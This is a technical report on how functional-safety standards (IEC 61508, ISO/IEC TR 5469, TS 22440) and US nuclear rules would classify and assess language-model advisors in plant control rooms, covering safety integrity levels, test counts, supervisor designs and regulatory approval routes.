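No language model advisor could receive a safety integrity level (SIL) under IEC 61508 as now written. A SIL applies to a safety function, and the function's software has to meet development requirements that a language model can't. Most owners will avoid the problem by declaring that their advisor performs no safety function. The standard allows this, but the owner must then keep the advisor separate from the safety equipment and treat bad advice as a possible cause of accidents.

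### From a hazard to a SIL

The method begins with the plant, before anyone has chosen safety equipment. The owner draws a boundary around part of it, such as a distillation column, and works out what could go wrong, how often and with what consequences. The owner then decides which safety functions to add and how much each must reduce the risk.

Suppose the column loses its cooling about once in ten years, and the pressure then rises until the column ruptures unless a protection stops it. The owner will tolerate one rupture in 50,000 years, so the protections together must reduce the risk by a factor of 5,000. A relief valve that fails one time in ten provides a factor of 10. An automatic shutdown, which cuts the heat when the pressure crosses a limit, must provide the remaining factor of 500, so it can fail on at most one demand in 500, a probability of 0.002.

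The ranges in the table come from *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a textbook chapter by a professor of safety systems. The shutdown falls in the SIL 2 range.

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | More than 10, up to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | More than 100, up to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
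| 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | More than 1,000, up to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | More than 10,000, up to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |

If the plant needs a function at least once a year, the hourly figures apply instead of the probabilities. Even SIL 1 then requires less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

The level also determines how strictly engineers must design, document and test the function. The SIL 1 failure probability looks easy for an advisor to achieve. An advisor that gives dangerous advice 3 times in 100 has a failure probability of 0.03, which is within the SIL 1 range. That number alone would not give it a SIL, because it must also meet the design, documentation and testing requirements.

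A vendor can't get a safety integrity level (SIL) for the advisor alone. The draft scope in *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, from the British standards body BSI, allows an assessor to apply the standard to part of a safety function but not to give that part a final SIL. "SIL 2 software" can only mean software good enough to use in a SIL 2 function.

### Random and systematic failure

A shutdown valve that sticks because its seal has worn out is an example of random hardware failure. Nobody knows when a particular valve will stick, but records from thousands of similar valves give a failure rate. An engineer can use the rate to calculate the probability of failure on demand, then reduce that probability by testing the valve more often or fitting a second one.

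A systematic failure has a definite cause in the design, the instructions or the way people work. The high-level switch at Buncefield failed this way because nobody had told the depot that its lever needed a padlock. A second switch of the same type, installed by the same people, would probably have failed too.

Software doesn't wear out, so its failures are systematic. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) quotes the car industry's safety standard, which describes such a failure as having a "certain cause that can only be eliminated by a change of the design" or of a related factor such as documentation. Khlaaf argues that methods designed for random component failures suit machine learning even less than they suit ordinary software.

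Engineers can't usually put a probability on systematic failure. A draft of the standard's software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), acknowledges this, but lets a developer who has met all the requirements claim that the function achieves its target. A software developer therefore can't claim the figure in the table from measurement alone and must follow the required methods.

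A language model's weights, instructions and retrieved text set the odds of a wrong answer. Its errors look random because it may answer the same question correctly at 18:40 and wrongly at 18:52. But if the odds of a wrong answer are one in five for a particular kind of overload, they are one in five on every copy of the model, and replacing the server won't change them.

Braband and Schäbe (2020), of Siemens Mobility and the certification body TÜV Rheinland, disagree. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, they propose counting an AI system's wrong outputs against the function's budget for random dangerous failures. The system would then have to be statistically predictable, but it wouldn't have to be deterministic. If they are right, an owner could measure an advisor's error rate and design the rest of the protection around it.

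The proposal applies only if the assessor can check the model itself, the training data represent real use, and someone can calculate the error probability well. Its worked example sorts objects into "left" and "right" using a single number. The paper calls this example academic because it assumes the true distribution is known. Nobody knows the true distribution of the questions operators will ask in an emergency, so the proposal is little help in assessing a language model, even if it works for a simple classifier.

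### Four software requirements a language model can't meet

Part 3 of the standard, which covers software, requires developers to specify what the software has to do, then design, code and test it in stages, checking each stage against the one before. The CASS Scheme Association's checklist for assessors, *CASS-508-SW* (2023), includes 18 items on design and development and four on modification.

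The first difficulty is writing the specification. Lundteigen's example is "The software shall trip the reactor on high pressure", which engineers expand until it names the pressure sensor, the input channel and the valve. A similar specification for a live advisor would have to define the right recommendation for every combination of alarms, outages and wording. Language model developers instead supply examples from which the model learns the behaviour, which *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) describes as implementing the specification indirectly.

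Traceability depends on the specification. An engineer should be able to start from the high-pressure requirement and find the code that implements it and the tests that check that code. In a language model, billions of weights contribute to an answer about pressure, and many of the same weights contribute to answers on unrelated subjects.

Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. If no test has entered the branch that handles a failed sensor, for example, the tester can see that this case is untested. A draft of the standard's first edition (IEC, 1997) recommends structure-based testing at SIL 1 and 2 and highly recommends it at SIL 3 and 4. A language model runs mostly the same arithmetic for every question, so a handful of questions could exercise nearly all of its program code. The tester would still have learned almost nothing about the model's next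 answer, because its behaviour depends on the weights.

Controlled modification means working out what a change affects before making it, then retesting those parts. The 1997 draft highly recommends this impact analysis at every level, and revalidation of the complete system at SIL 3 and 4. Retraining can alter weights throughout a model, so its developer can't show that improving its answers about breakers hasn't changed its answers about transformers. The only safe assumption is that the change has affected everything. NERC's change rules require checking only that the security controls still work, so IEC 61508 comes much closer to covering what an operator needs to know.

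Lundteigen recounts that many engineers raised similar objections to software when programmable controllers appeared in the 1980s. They doubted that safety systems should use the controllers, because software was harder to understand than relays, could hide faults for years and was easy to change badly. The industry overcame these objections partly by restricting how people write safety software, for example by limiting the programming languages and features they may use. It might one day restrict AI in a similar way, but no known restriction makes a large language model as easy to check as a short control program.

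*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes that when software uses machine learning, developers write an assurance case instead of following fixed rules for each SIL. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the measures they chose are sufficient for the particular use. This is a reasonable way to examine an advisor, but it would not give the owner a SIL.

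### What the standard says about AI

Table A.2 in Part 3 grades software design techniques for each SIL. Row 5, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", has no recommendation at SIL 1 and is "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. The row appears in the 1997 draft, and Braband and Schäbe cite it from the standard itself. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) attributes it to the second edition (IEC, 2010), which is still in force.

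The row covers a safety system that repairs itself while running, so it doesn't apply to an advisor that tells an operator to cut the heat, although people often cite it as a ban on AI. Part 7 of the standard, which Braband and Schäbe quote, describes AI that forecasts and corrects faults using rules that engineers might derive directly from the specifications. That sounds like the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s. *AI at work* (2021) points out that Part 7 even calls such support "very efficient". "Not recommended" is also weaker than a prohibition, because a developer can still use the technique if they justify it and the assessor agrees.

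*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reads the row more broadly, as advice against AI in general from SIL 2 upwards. It cites another table in Part 3, which lists properties that AI may make harder to achieve, including correctness, predictable behaviour and a design that engineers can verify. Lundteigen draws on the same table and concludes that the 2010 edition does not permit AI. That conclusion overstates row 5, but it fairly summarises what happens when a developer tries to satisfy the rest of Part 3. Deleting the row would not help a language model meet the four requirements above. Those requirements apply from SIL 1, so the row's lack of a recommendation at that level does not help either.

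A third edition of IEC 61508 is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. Voting on it closed on 13 November 2026, according to the standards catalogue page Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*. The new edition will mention AI more explicitly but settle little about it. It defines three "software technology classes" for AI, taken from ISO/IEC TR 5469, based on how far existing safety standards can be applied to a technology. The 2025 draft of Part 1 covers class I, and class II if the developer also meets the additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. It doesn't list class III as covered, although the Part 3 draft in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3* does.

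The IEC's draft of Part 3 addresses AI only in the scope section, by referring the reader to other documents. The list of changes in Genorma's *IEC 61508-3 ED3* includes new requirements for regression testing (repeating old tests after a change) but doesn't mention row 5, so the row may remain in the new edition.

One note in the Part 1 draft could mislead buyers. It allows the SIL concept to apply to hardware that runs software of any of the three classes, so a vendor could truthfully advertise a server as suitable for SIL 2 even if the language model running on it meets none of the software requirements.

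### How many tests would an advisor have to pass?

Suppose an advisor gives dangerous advice on a fraction p of demands. It passes a randomly chosen test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below p needs enough tests that an advisor no better than p would pass them all at most 5 per cent of the time:

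(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure probability to rule out | Upper limit of | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | SIL 1 | 29 |
| 0.01 | SIL 2 | 299 |
| 0.001 | SIL 3 | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | SIL 4 | 29,956 |

If no test fails, the number of tests needed is always close to 3 divided by p, the failure probability. If one fails, the tester can continue but needs more tests. For a probability of 0.01, the total rises from 299 to 473.

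These test counts are small for software. A vendor could run 29,956 questions through a model in a day, although engineers would need much longer to decide which answers were dangerous. If tests were enough, an advisor could qualify for SIL 1 within a few hours.

The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of real demands. Testers tend to write clear questions about situations they have thought of. Real questions may come from an operator who mistypes a line number while two sensors are out of service, and passing 2,995 tests is little evidence that the advisor would answer such questions correctly.

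It also assumes that the tests are independent, but a model's errors cluster. Braband and Schäbe note that if a classifier misjudges one training example near the boundary between two categories, it will probably misjudge a group of similar cases. Suppose a tester writes 60 overload scenarios and rewords each one 50 times, making 3,000 tests. If the errors depend mostly on the scenario, the series is equivalent to only about 60 independent tests. Passing it would show that the failure probability is below about 0.05, which is in the SIL 1 range, whereas counting all 3,000 tests as independent would suggest SIL 3.

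A new model restarts the count, because the old results came from software that is no longer running. A new system prompt also restarts it, and a new manual can too. If a vendor updates its model every month, the tester also needs new questions every month, because a developer can tune a model to pass the old ones.

Even a perfect test result would satisfy only part of the standard. The 1997 draft lists probabilistic testing as one technique among many, recommended at SIL 2 and 3 and highly recommended at SIL 4. *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), a blog post by the consultancy Gofore, says it is still an open question how much statistical testing is enough for software that isn't deterministic, and suggests that an answer is not close.

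### Software proven in use

The standard also has a route for software with a long record of service. Braband and Schäbe put the minimum at 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. The SIL 4 figure is 3 divided by 10⁻⁸, the hourly failure rate that SIL 4 software must stay below.

One advisor would have to run for about 340 years to accumulate three million hours, and 100 control rooms running the same advisor continuously would need nearly three and a half years. That is possible for a pressure sensor that a manufacturer sells unchanged for a decade, but much harder for an advisor, because all 100 control rooms would have to keep the same model and use it in similar conditions. Braband and Schäbe find that developers rarely accumulate such records.

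This route also requires someone to notice every failure. Operators will report a sensor that reads zero, but an operator who follows slightly harmful advice on a mild day may never find out that it was wrong. Hours without a reported failure are also weak evidence if nobody consulted the advisor in an emergency, because it had no chance to fail in one. The third edition revises the guidance on this route, adding explanations and examples, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3*, but models will still change just as often.

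### Declaring that the advisor performs no safety function

For most advisors, the owner can sensibly decide that no SIL is needed. In the column example, the automatic shutdown and the relief valve provide all the required risk reduction, whatever the advisor recommends. Braband and Schäbe agree that assistance systems normally need no SIL if a person can always override them, but they still want a hazard and risk analysis to confirm this.

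The analysis has to include the advisor as a source of hazards, as IEC 61508 does with the ordinary control system. That system needs no SIL if the owner doesn't rely on it for protection, but its malfunctions can create the dangerous situations that the safety functions must handle, and so can bad advice. Suppose that once in five years the column's operator follows a recommendation that sends the pressure towards the limit. Together with the cooling failures, that makes three demands on the shutdown in ten years instead of one. To keep ruptures equally rare, the shutdown's probability of failure must fall from 0.002 to about 0.0007, which raises its required level from SIL 2 to SIL 3 even though the advisor has no SIL of its own.

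The owner might dispute the figure of once in five years, and nobody has good data on how often operators follow harmful advice. But a very low figure needs justification. An owner who assumed less than one dangerous recommendation in 100,000 hours would be claiming SIL 1 performance for software that has not been shown to achieve it.

The other obligation is to keep safety functions separate from other functions in both hardware and software, which is an item on Lundteigen's sample assessment checklist. If the two share a computer, the owner must show that the ordinary software can't interfere with the safety functions, or treat all of the software as safety-related. According to the IEC's draft, non-interference requires that one program can't alter another's memory or use so much processor time that the other runs late. A language model needs a lot of memory and processor time, so it is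 simpler to run it on a separate computer.

Even when the computers are separate, an operator can carry bad advice from one to the other. Operators sometimes bypass a shutdown function temporarily, for maintenance or during start-up. If an advisor recommends raising the heat and bypassing a high-pressure trip that it has wrongly identified as faulty, one error both creates the demand and removes the protection. The 1-in-500 calculation assumes this doesn't happen. An owner can prevent it by requiring someone to authorise each bypass without using the advisor.

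The declaration also stops being true if the plant starts to rely on the advice for protection. Under BSI's draft of Part 1, a person can be part of a safety-related system, and under the draft of Part 3, software that communicates with people is safety-related when it belongs to such a system. For example, a design may call for an alarm and an operator response, instead of an automatic trip, when the shutdown's pressure sensor fails. If the written response is to ask the live advisor what to do, the advisor has become part of the safety function. Whether an owner should ever rely on an operator in this way depends partly on how IEC 61511 treats credited operator actions.

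### How the three advisors would be classified

| Advisor | Does it perform a safety function? | What could change that | What the hazard analysis should include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure search tool | No | Emergency procedures depend on its answers | A wrong pressure limit or a missing step |
| Live advisor | No, if the automatic protections are sufficient without it | The owner counts an operator's response to its advice as a protection | Advice that causes an upset or leads to a bypass |
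| Command-drafting advisor | No, but it acts as part of the control system | The owner relies on its commands to bring the plant to a safe state | A wrong sequence that runs after approval, or a command that reaches the safety equipment |

The procedure search tool can come under the standard if engineers use it to develop safety software, because Part 3 also covers support tools. An engineer who asked the tool for the column's pressure limit and typed the answer into the shutdown logic could put a systematic fault into a SIL 2 function. The engineer should take the number from the approved document instead.

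The main danger with the live advisor is that the owner leaves it out of the analysis. Lundteigen describes a control system as one that responds to the process or an operator and sends signals to the equipment. An advisor that only displays text doesn't fit that description, so a team analyzing the control system's failures could miss it.

The command-drafting advisor does fit once an operator approves a sequence. It should connect only to the ordinary control system and have no means of changing a trip limit or starting a bypass. Otherwise one careless approval could disable the shutdown that the owner's declaration depends on.

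Lundteigen gives the example of an independent assessor returning to a working plant every five years, a much longer interval than NERC's 15 months. Unless the owner treats growing reliance on an advisor as a change to the plant, the advisor's classification may go unreviewed until the next visit.

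## How do the newer standards on AI in functional safety treat advice?

The newer standards barely address advice specifically. The main published document, ISO/IEC TR 5469, classifies AI by whether it is part of a safety function, was used to develop one, or could affect one from outside. A live advisor would usually belong in the last group. The document offers no adequate set of methods for a technology as hard to verify as a language model. It is more useful for its designs in which conventional software limits what the AI can do. The follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is still a draft.

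ISO and IEC published TR 5469 in January 2024, and India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It is a technical report with no requirements, so an advisor can't comply with or violate it. According to Ladkin (2024) in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, the report could still matter in a lawsuit, because courts treat such documents as evidence of what the profession considers good practice.

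### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 first assigns a usage level. The examples for A2, C and D below are its own, and the others are illustrations.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make decisions automatically | A camera system that stops a machine when a person comes near |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but can't make decisions automatically | Diagnostics inside the system |
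| B1 | Used only to develop a safety-related system, whose finished function can decide automatically | A tool that helps write shutdown logic |
| B2 | Used only to develop a safety-related system, whose finished function can't decide automatically | A tool that helps write the logic for a warning display |
| C | Not part of a safety function, but can affect one indirectly | AI that changes how often a safety system has to act |
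| D | Not part of a safety function, and separated so that it can't affect one | AI confined to a software sandbox |

Level C also includes AI that clearly adds protection, provided the risk would still be acceptable if it failed.

The technology class depends on how well engineers can verify the AI. Class I covers AI that they can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. For class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify extra methods that fill the gap. For class III, no known methods fill the gap.

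Class I technology can follow existing standards at any level. Class II needs additional requirements, which depend on the level. For class III, TR 5469 has no adequate set of methods to recommend at levels A1 to C. At level D the class makes no difference, because safety depends on the separation. At levels A1 to C, the AI may learn only during development, so an advisor that kept learning from operators' corrections while in service would be acceptable only at level D.

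One product can contain technology of several classes. TR 5469 puts the C++ libraries beneath a neural network in class I and says the deep learning model itself is more likely to be in class II or III. A large language model that answers free-form questions probably belongs in class III, since it lacks the specification and traceability that a safety function needs. A narrower tool might reach class II. For example, if a model could only choose one of 40 approved procedures, engineers could list every possible output and test its choices against thousands of recorded alarms.

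### Where the three advisors belong

| Advisor | Most likely level | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure search tool | D, or C if operators rely on it while running the plant | B1 if engineers use it to develop an automatic shutdown |
| Live advisor | C | A2 if the owner counts the operator's response to its advice as a protection |
| Command-drafting advisor | C | A2 if the owner counts its sequences as a protection; arguably A1 if operators approve everything |

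The live advisor is the easiest to classify. In the distillation column example, bad advice made the automatic shutdown act more often, which is the kind of effect TR 5469 uses to illustrate level C.

The consequences are less clear, because level C and class III together lead to the entry with no known methods. That entry is about achieving enough risk reduction, and an owner who relies on the shutdown doesn't need the advisor to provide any. It is therefore more reasonable to read the entry as letting the owner use the advisor, provided the owner doesn't assume its advice is usually safe and designs the shutdown for the extra demands. An assessor could still read it as advice not to use the tool at all.

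Level C is the safer classification for the search tool if operators use it during a shift. The tool has no connection to the plant, which seems to place it at level D, but a sandbox only separates programs and doesn't stop an operator from acting on a wrong answer.

The tool's main job, giving operators their instructions, may also be outside the scope of TR 5469. The report describes three ways to reduce risk, in order of priority: safer design, protective devices, and information for end users. It covers AI in protective devices but "makes no provision of methodology" for AI in the other two, and the tool's instructions look a lot like information for end users.

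It is unclear whether Level A1 covers the command-drafting advisor. The level applies where automated decision-making is "possible", and TR 5469 doesn't address an operator who has to approve each decision but never rejects one. TR 5469 does list "assistance" among its levels of automation, defined as a system that assists an operator, but attaches no particular requirements to it.

### Supervisors, fallbacks and redundancy

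TR 5469 describes three designs that make a system safer without making the AI itself more reliable. Any one of them is sufficient according to the document, but an owner can combine them.

In the first, conventional software supervises the AI and keeps its output within safe limits. TR 5469 warns that if the limits are too tight, the AI ends up imitating the supervising software and adds nothing.

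Another design has a fallback that doesn't use AI. A monitor switches to the fallback when it detects unfamiliar inputs or unsafe outputs. The fallback can be a simpler controller or a safe default, such as turning off the power. For an advisor, the obvious default is to show no advice and send the operator to the manual. That may not be safe while a line is overloaded, because the line keeps heating up. The monitor is also hard to build. TR 5469 notes that classifiers often fail silently, giving wrong answers with high confidence, and language models can do the same.

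The third design is redundancy, in which several AI components produce outputs and a voter compares or combines them. TR 5469 recommends making the components different, for example by using separate teams, training data and hardware. Even two language models from rival companies may make the same errors, because they may have learned from much of the same public text. Voting is also difficult when two different switching sequences are both correct.

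The supervisor can also be a person who approves the system's decisions. TR 5469 suggests showing that person a simulation of what each decision would do. But it warns that human supervision sometimes doesn't reduce the risk enough and can add new risks. In its example, an autonomous car is driving slowly because of black ice. The driver doesn't know about the ice, sees no reason to go so slowly, and takes over.

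### Checking a switching sequence with a power-flow program

The command-drafting advisor suits a conventional supervisor best, because software can read its output as a list of exact actions. For example, every sequence might have to pass through a power-flow program, which calculates how much power each line would carry after each step. The program contains no AI, so engineers can specify and test it in the usual way.

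The remaining line in the storm example can carry 500 megawatts indefinitely and is carrying 560. The advisor drafts a sequence that moves 80 megawatts of output from the eastern power station to the western one. Each megawatt moved takes 0.75 megawatts off the line, so its flow falls by 60 megawatts to exactly 500. The flow on a neighbouring line rises from 270 to 290 megawatts, which is within its limit of 300. The program accepts the sequence.

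In another draft, the advisor writes breaker 21 instead of breaker 12. Opening breaker 21 would disconnect the neighbouring line. The program calculates that 162 of that line's 270 megawatts would move onto the overloaded line, bringing it to 722 megawatts, or 144 per cent of its limit. It rejects the draft before the operator can approve it, catching the mistake that the IEC 62443 checks would have let through.

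It is better for the program to reject a sequence only if, after some step, a line is above its limit and carrying more than it did at the start. If the program rejected every sequence that left a line above its limit after any step, it would reject a good plan that moved the 80 megawatts in two steps of 40, because the line would still carry 530 after the first.

This check guarantees that no accepted sequence will overload a line or worsen an existing overload, provided the program's data and grid model are correct and the grid doesn't change before the sequence runs. The guarantee doesn't depend on the language model, so it still holds if the vendor replaces the model. It also requires that every sequence go through the program, and that the program repeat the check when the operator approves the sequence.

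The check still misses several kinds of bad advice:

- **A harmless but useless sequence.** Moving 80 megawatts between two stations that barely affect the line might reduce its flow by only 1.6 megawatts. The program would accept this, and the operator would lose several of the fifteen minutes. A rule that the sequence must end the overload would catch it, but would also reject one that brought the line down to 510 megawatts and bought valuable time. Showing the operator the predicted flow is probably better than a plain pass or fail.
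- **A wrong picture of the grid.** Suppose engineers have lowered the neighbouring line's limit to 280 megawatts because of a damaged joint, but nobody has updated the database. The program would accept the 290. If the advisor reads the same database, both make the same mistake.
- **A recommendation to do nothing.** There is no sequence to check, so the program never runs and the line stays at 560 megawatts. The utility needs a separate overload alarm that works whatever the advisor recommends.
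- **A different danger.** A sequence might energise a line that a repair crew is working on without overloading anything. It might also rely on a generator that takes twenty minutes to change its output. TR 5469 warns that simple limits usually don't suit systems that respond with a delay.

Engineers could add checks for voltage, work permits, generator speed and the loss of another line. But as the checks improve, the language model has less to contribute. Conventional optimisation software can often find the 80-megawatt change by itself, leaving the model to read the maintenance notes and explain the plan.

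The same method is harder to use with a live advisor that writes ordinary sentences, because another program would first have to turn advice like "ease off the eastern station a little" into a number, and might get it wrong. A power-flow program can't check the procedure search tool's answers, but simple software could confirm that each quotation appears word for word in the current manual.

### The "oracular subsystems" critique

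In an August 2024 paper in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's journal, Ladkin argues that TR 5469 is based on too narrow a picture of AI. In that picture, a model holds knowledge about some subject, and an algorithm queries it to produce a result such as a prediction. Ladkin calls the model an oracle, hence the term "oracular subsystem". The picture suits a theorem prover, in which a general logic engine uses a specialised procedure, such as one for arithmetic.

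Ladkin concludes that TR 5469 will not adequately address the safety of adaptive controllers, in which a neural network adjusts a machine's commands as conditions change. NASA tested one on a modified F-15 fighter. It was meant to let the pilot keep flying normally after the aircraft lost some of its control surfaces. The network is part of the controller. It produces commands to the aircraft instead of predictions, and it doesn't query a separate store of knowledge. If it is wrong, the aircraft may do something dangerous. Ladkin therefore rejects the claim that the algorithm contains little knowledge of its own and that existing standards can often cover it.

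The drafters don't appear to have published a reply, but the final text already differs from the wording Ladkin quotes, which seems to come from a draft. The final version describes AI as a model plus parameters, with most of the knowledge in the parameters. This description fits a neural network controller, whose parameters are its learned weights. The final version also defines "AI model", a term whose absence Ladkin criticises. His criticism about feedback still holds, because the final version leaves it out and, according to a note, its main diagram omits the loops in systems that change the real-world situation.

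The paper explicitly excludes language models, and its main objection mostly doesn't apply to them. A procedure search tool is an oracle in the sense that the operator asks a question and gets an answer, so TR 5469's description fits this tool better than it fits the F-15.

The point about feedback does apply to a live advisor, because its advice changes the grid and so changes the measurements it receives next. Suppose the generators need ten minutes to move the 80 megawatts. After three minutes the measurements still show an overload, so the advisor recommends moving another 80. Each recommendation might look reasonable when tested separately, but together they could overload the neighbouring line.

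Ladkin also proposes judging these systems by whether their questions have definite answers, whether their answers are accurate, and whether they can produce a chain of reasoning that justifies those answers. Safety analysts would then need to know which questions the system will receive and whether it answers them accurately. This is a good test for an advisor, but it is hard to pass when operators can ask anything. "What is this line's emergency rating?" has a definite answer, but "What should I do?" may have several good ones. A language model can also write a convincing justification that has little to do with how it reached the answer, so a page reference that the operator can check is more useful.

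### ISO/IEC TS 22440 is still a draft

TS 22440 is meant to turn this material into requirements in Part 1, guidance in Part 2 and worked examples in Part 3. It began as a single project, which the committees replaced with three on 6 May 2024, according to catalogue entries for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. All three parts were still in development in November 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Comments on a committee draft of Part 3 closed in April 2026, and in June the slides in ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) still listed TS 22440 as a draft. ISO and IEC do not appear to have published any part since.

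The public descriptions mention neither language models nor advice to operators. According to *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 covers AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and AI used to develop or verify safety functions. Part 2 applies to all types of AI unless it specifies otherwise and covers machine learning in particular detail, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. Language models are therefore included in principle, and Part 3 could still contain an example about an advisor. ELISA also mentions an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, which could help an engineer who wants to use a search tool while writing shutdown logic.

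It is still an open question how much to demand of AI that provides less protection than SIL 1. Some people would regulate it lightly, according to a mailing-list post by Kindermann, the head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs (*ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, 2025). Kindermann would still ask developers to manage requirements, control configurations and provide solid proof that the concept works, and describes this as the group's direction. These demands would be a sensible minimum for advisors, since their owners will rarely claim a SIL for them.

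Other groups on the same AI committee are working on subjects closer to advice. ETUC lists projects on the risks of generative AI, on human oversight, and on assessing the quality of systems that answer text prompts with text. The functional safety group is not responsible for any of these, so someone assessing an advisor would have to combine documents that different groups wrote for different purposes.

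The delay also affects IEC 61508, because the draft third edition relies on TS 22440 for its additional requirements on class II AI. If the final version does too, it may refer developers to requirements that ISO and IEC haven't yet published.

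## Would US nuclear rules allow an advisor in the control room?

A US nuclear station could probably put a procedure search tool in its control room today without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It might also be able to install a live advisor if the station's safety analysis doesn't depend on the advice. A command-drafting advisor that could reach the reactor's safety systems would almost certainly need NRC approval and would be very hard to justify.

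The NRC has no regulation specifically for language models. The rules that apply depend on what the equipment does, how the plant's licence documents describe it and who operates the controls. *Status report on regulatory criteria*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, points out that different requirements can apply to AI used for training, for planning maintenance or for setting a plant's operating limits.

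The NRC's regulations are in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR) and are binding. The NRC also publishes non-binding regulatory guides. Each describes a method that the staff will accept, but a station can propose another.

### Is the advisor safety-related?

Equipment is safety-related if the station relies on it during or after an accident to keep the reactor's cooling system intact, to shut the reactor down, or to prevent or limit a serious release of radiation. Most of the strictest rules apply only to this equipment.

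The failed pump was a main feedwater pump, which supplies water to the steam generators. At a typical pressurised water reactor, the main feedwater pumps are not safety-related, because separate, safety-related auxiliary pumps start automatically if the main ones stop. An advisor that finds the procedure for a lost main pump, or suggests starting a standby one, is not safety-related either.

An advisor can become safety-related if the station starts to rely on its advice. When a steam generator tube breaks, radioactive water leaks into the steam system. The safety analysis typically counts on operators to identify the damaged generator and isolate it in time, which is called a credited operator action. If operators can do this in time with their existing instruments, a live advisor that also identifies the generator is an extra. But if they need the advisor to meet the time limit, the station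 is relying on it, and it becomes very hard to argue that the advisor is not safety-related.

### Can the station install it without approval?

A station's final safety analysis report describes its equipment, procedures and accident analyses. Under 10 CFR 50.59, the station can change what the report describes without prior approval unless the change alters the technical specifications (the operating limits in its licence) or meets any of eight criteria. The criteria include a more than minimal increase in the frequency of an accident and the possibility of a new type of accident.

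Engineers first screen the change. If it has no adverse effect on a function described in the report, or on how people perform or control that function, they don't have to apply the eight criteria. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.187 covers how to do this and draws on NEI 96-07, a guideline from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association.

A procedure search tool should usually pass the screening, because the approved procedures stay in force and operators still follow them. This reason would not apply if the station withdrew the procedures and let operators work from the tool's summaries.

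The live advisor is a less clear case. NEI 96-07's appendix on digital changes divides an operator's work into detecting a problem, assessing the situation, planning a response and carrying it out. A change is adverse if it makes any of these harder, slower or more prone to error. At the screening stage, NEI 96-07 doesn't let engineers offset a harmful effect with a helpful one. An advisor that sometimes misleads operators should therefore be evaluated against the eight criteria, even if, as the station would argue, perhaps correctly, it usually makes assessment and planning easier.

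The criterion on accident frequency shows how much evidence this could take. Where a station can calculate a frequency, NEI 96-07 treats an increase of up to 10 per cent as minimal. Suppose the safety report assumes one loss of feedwater every ten years. To stay within that limit, bad advice could cause at most one more per century. If operators consulted the advisor about feedwater 200 times a year, no more than one consultation in 20,000 could end in a loss of feedwater. Ruling out a higher rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about 60,000 trials without a failure, by the formula used earlier for safety integrity levels. The trials would have to include operators, since they would reject some of the bad advice.

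NEI 96-07 also allows engineering judgement, and a station would almost certainly use that instead. The result would then depend largely on how confident the station's engineers were that operators would catch a mistake.

The command-drafting advisor could also cause a software common cause failure, in which one software error affects several pieces of equipment at once. A station may have analysed the failures of a feedwater pump and a turbine valve separately, on the assumption that they have separate controls. That assumption would be wrong if one program drafted the commands for both. NRC's 2018 *Designing Digital Upgrades in Instrumentation and Control Systems* lets a station argue that such a failure is sufficiently unlikely, based on the design's features, the quality of the development process and operating experience. A language model would do badly on at least the last two, for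 the same reasons that it can't meet IEC 61508's software requirements.

The NRC is revising this guidance. A draft published on 20 November 2026 removes wording that seemed to stop stations from using 50.59 to upgrade the reactor protection system and the system that starts the emergency equipment, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026). Comments are open for 30 days. The draft would make it easier to install ordinary digital equipment but would not change the eight criteria.

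Some newer reactors will be able to use a risk-based alternative to the 50.59 criteria. The NRC (2026) accepted this alternative in Regulatory Guide 1.261, issued in June, for plants licensed under a particular industry method.

The station makes the 50.59 decision itself. It must keep a written evaluation and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months, but a change that passes the initial screening normally doesn't appear in that summary. NRC inspectors can examine the screening records, but they would need a reason to look at that change.

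### Quality assurance and digital equipment

Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50 sets 18 quality assurance criteria for safety-related equipment and work, including design control, purchasing and corrective action. A safety-related advisor would have to meet them. Appendix B also affects how staff can use answers from advisors that aren't safety-related.

For example, Appendix B requires the station to control which documents its staff work from, so that they have the current, approved version. An operator who follows a search tool's paraphrase of a safety-related procedure isn't following the approved document. It also requires someone to verify safety-related designs, and that person shouldn't use the search tool to check a number that came from the tool.

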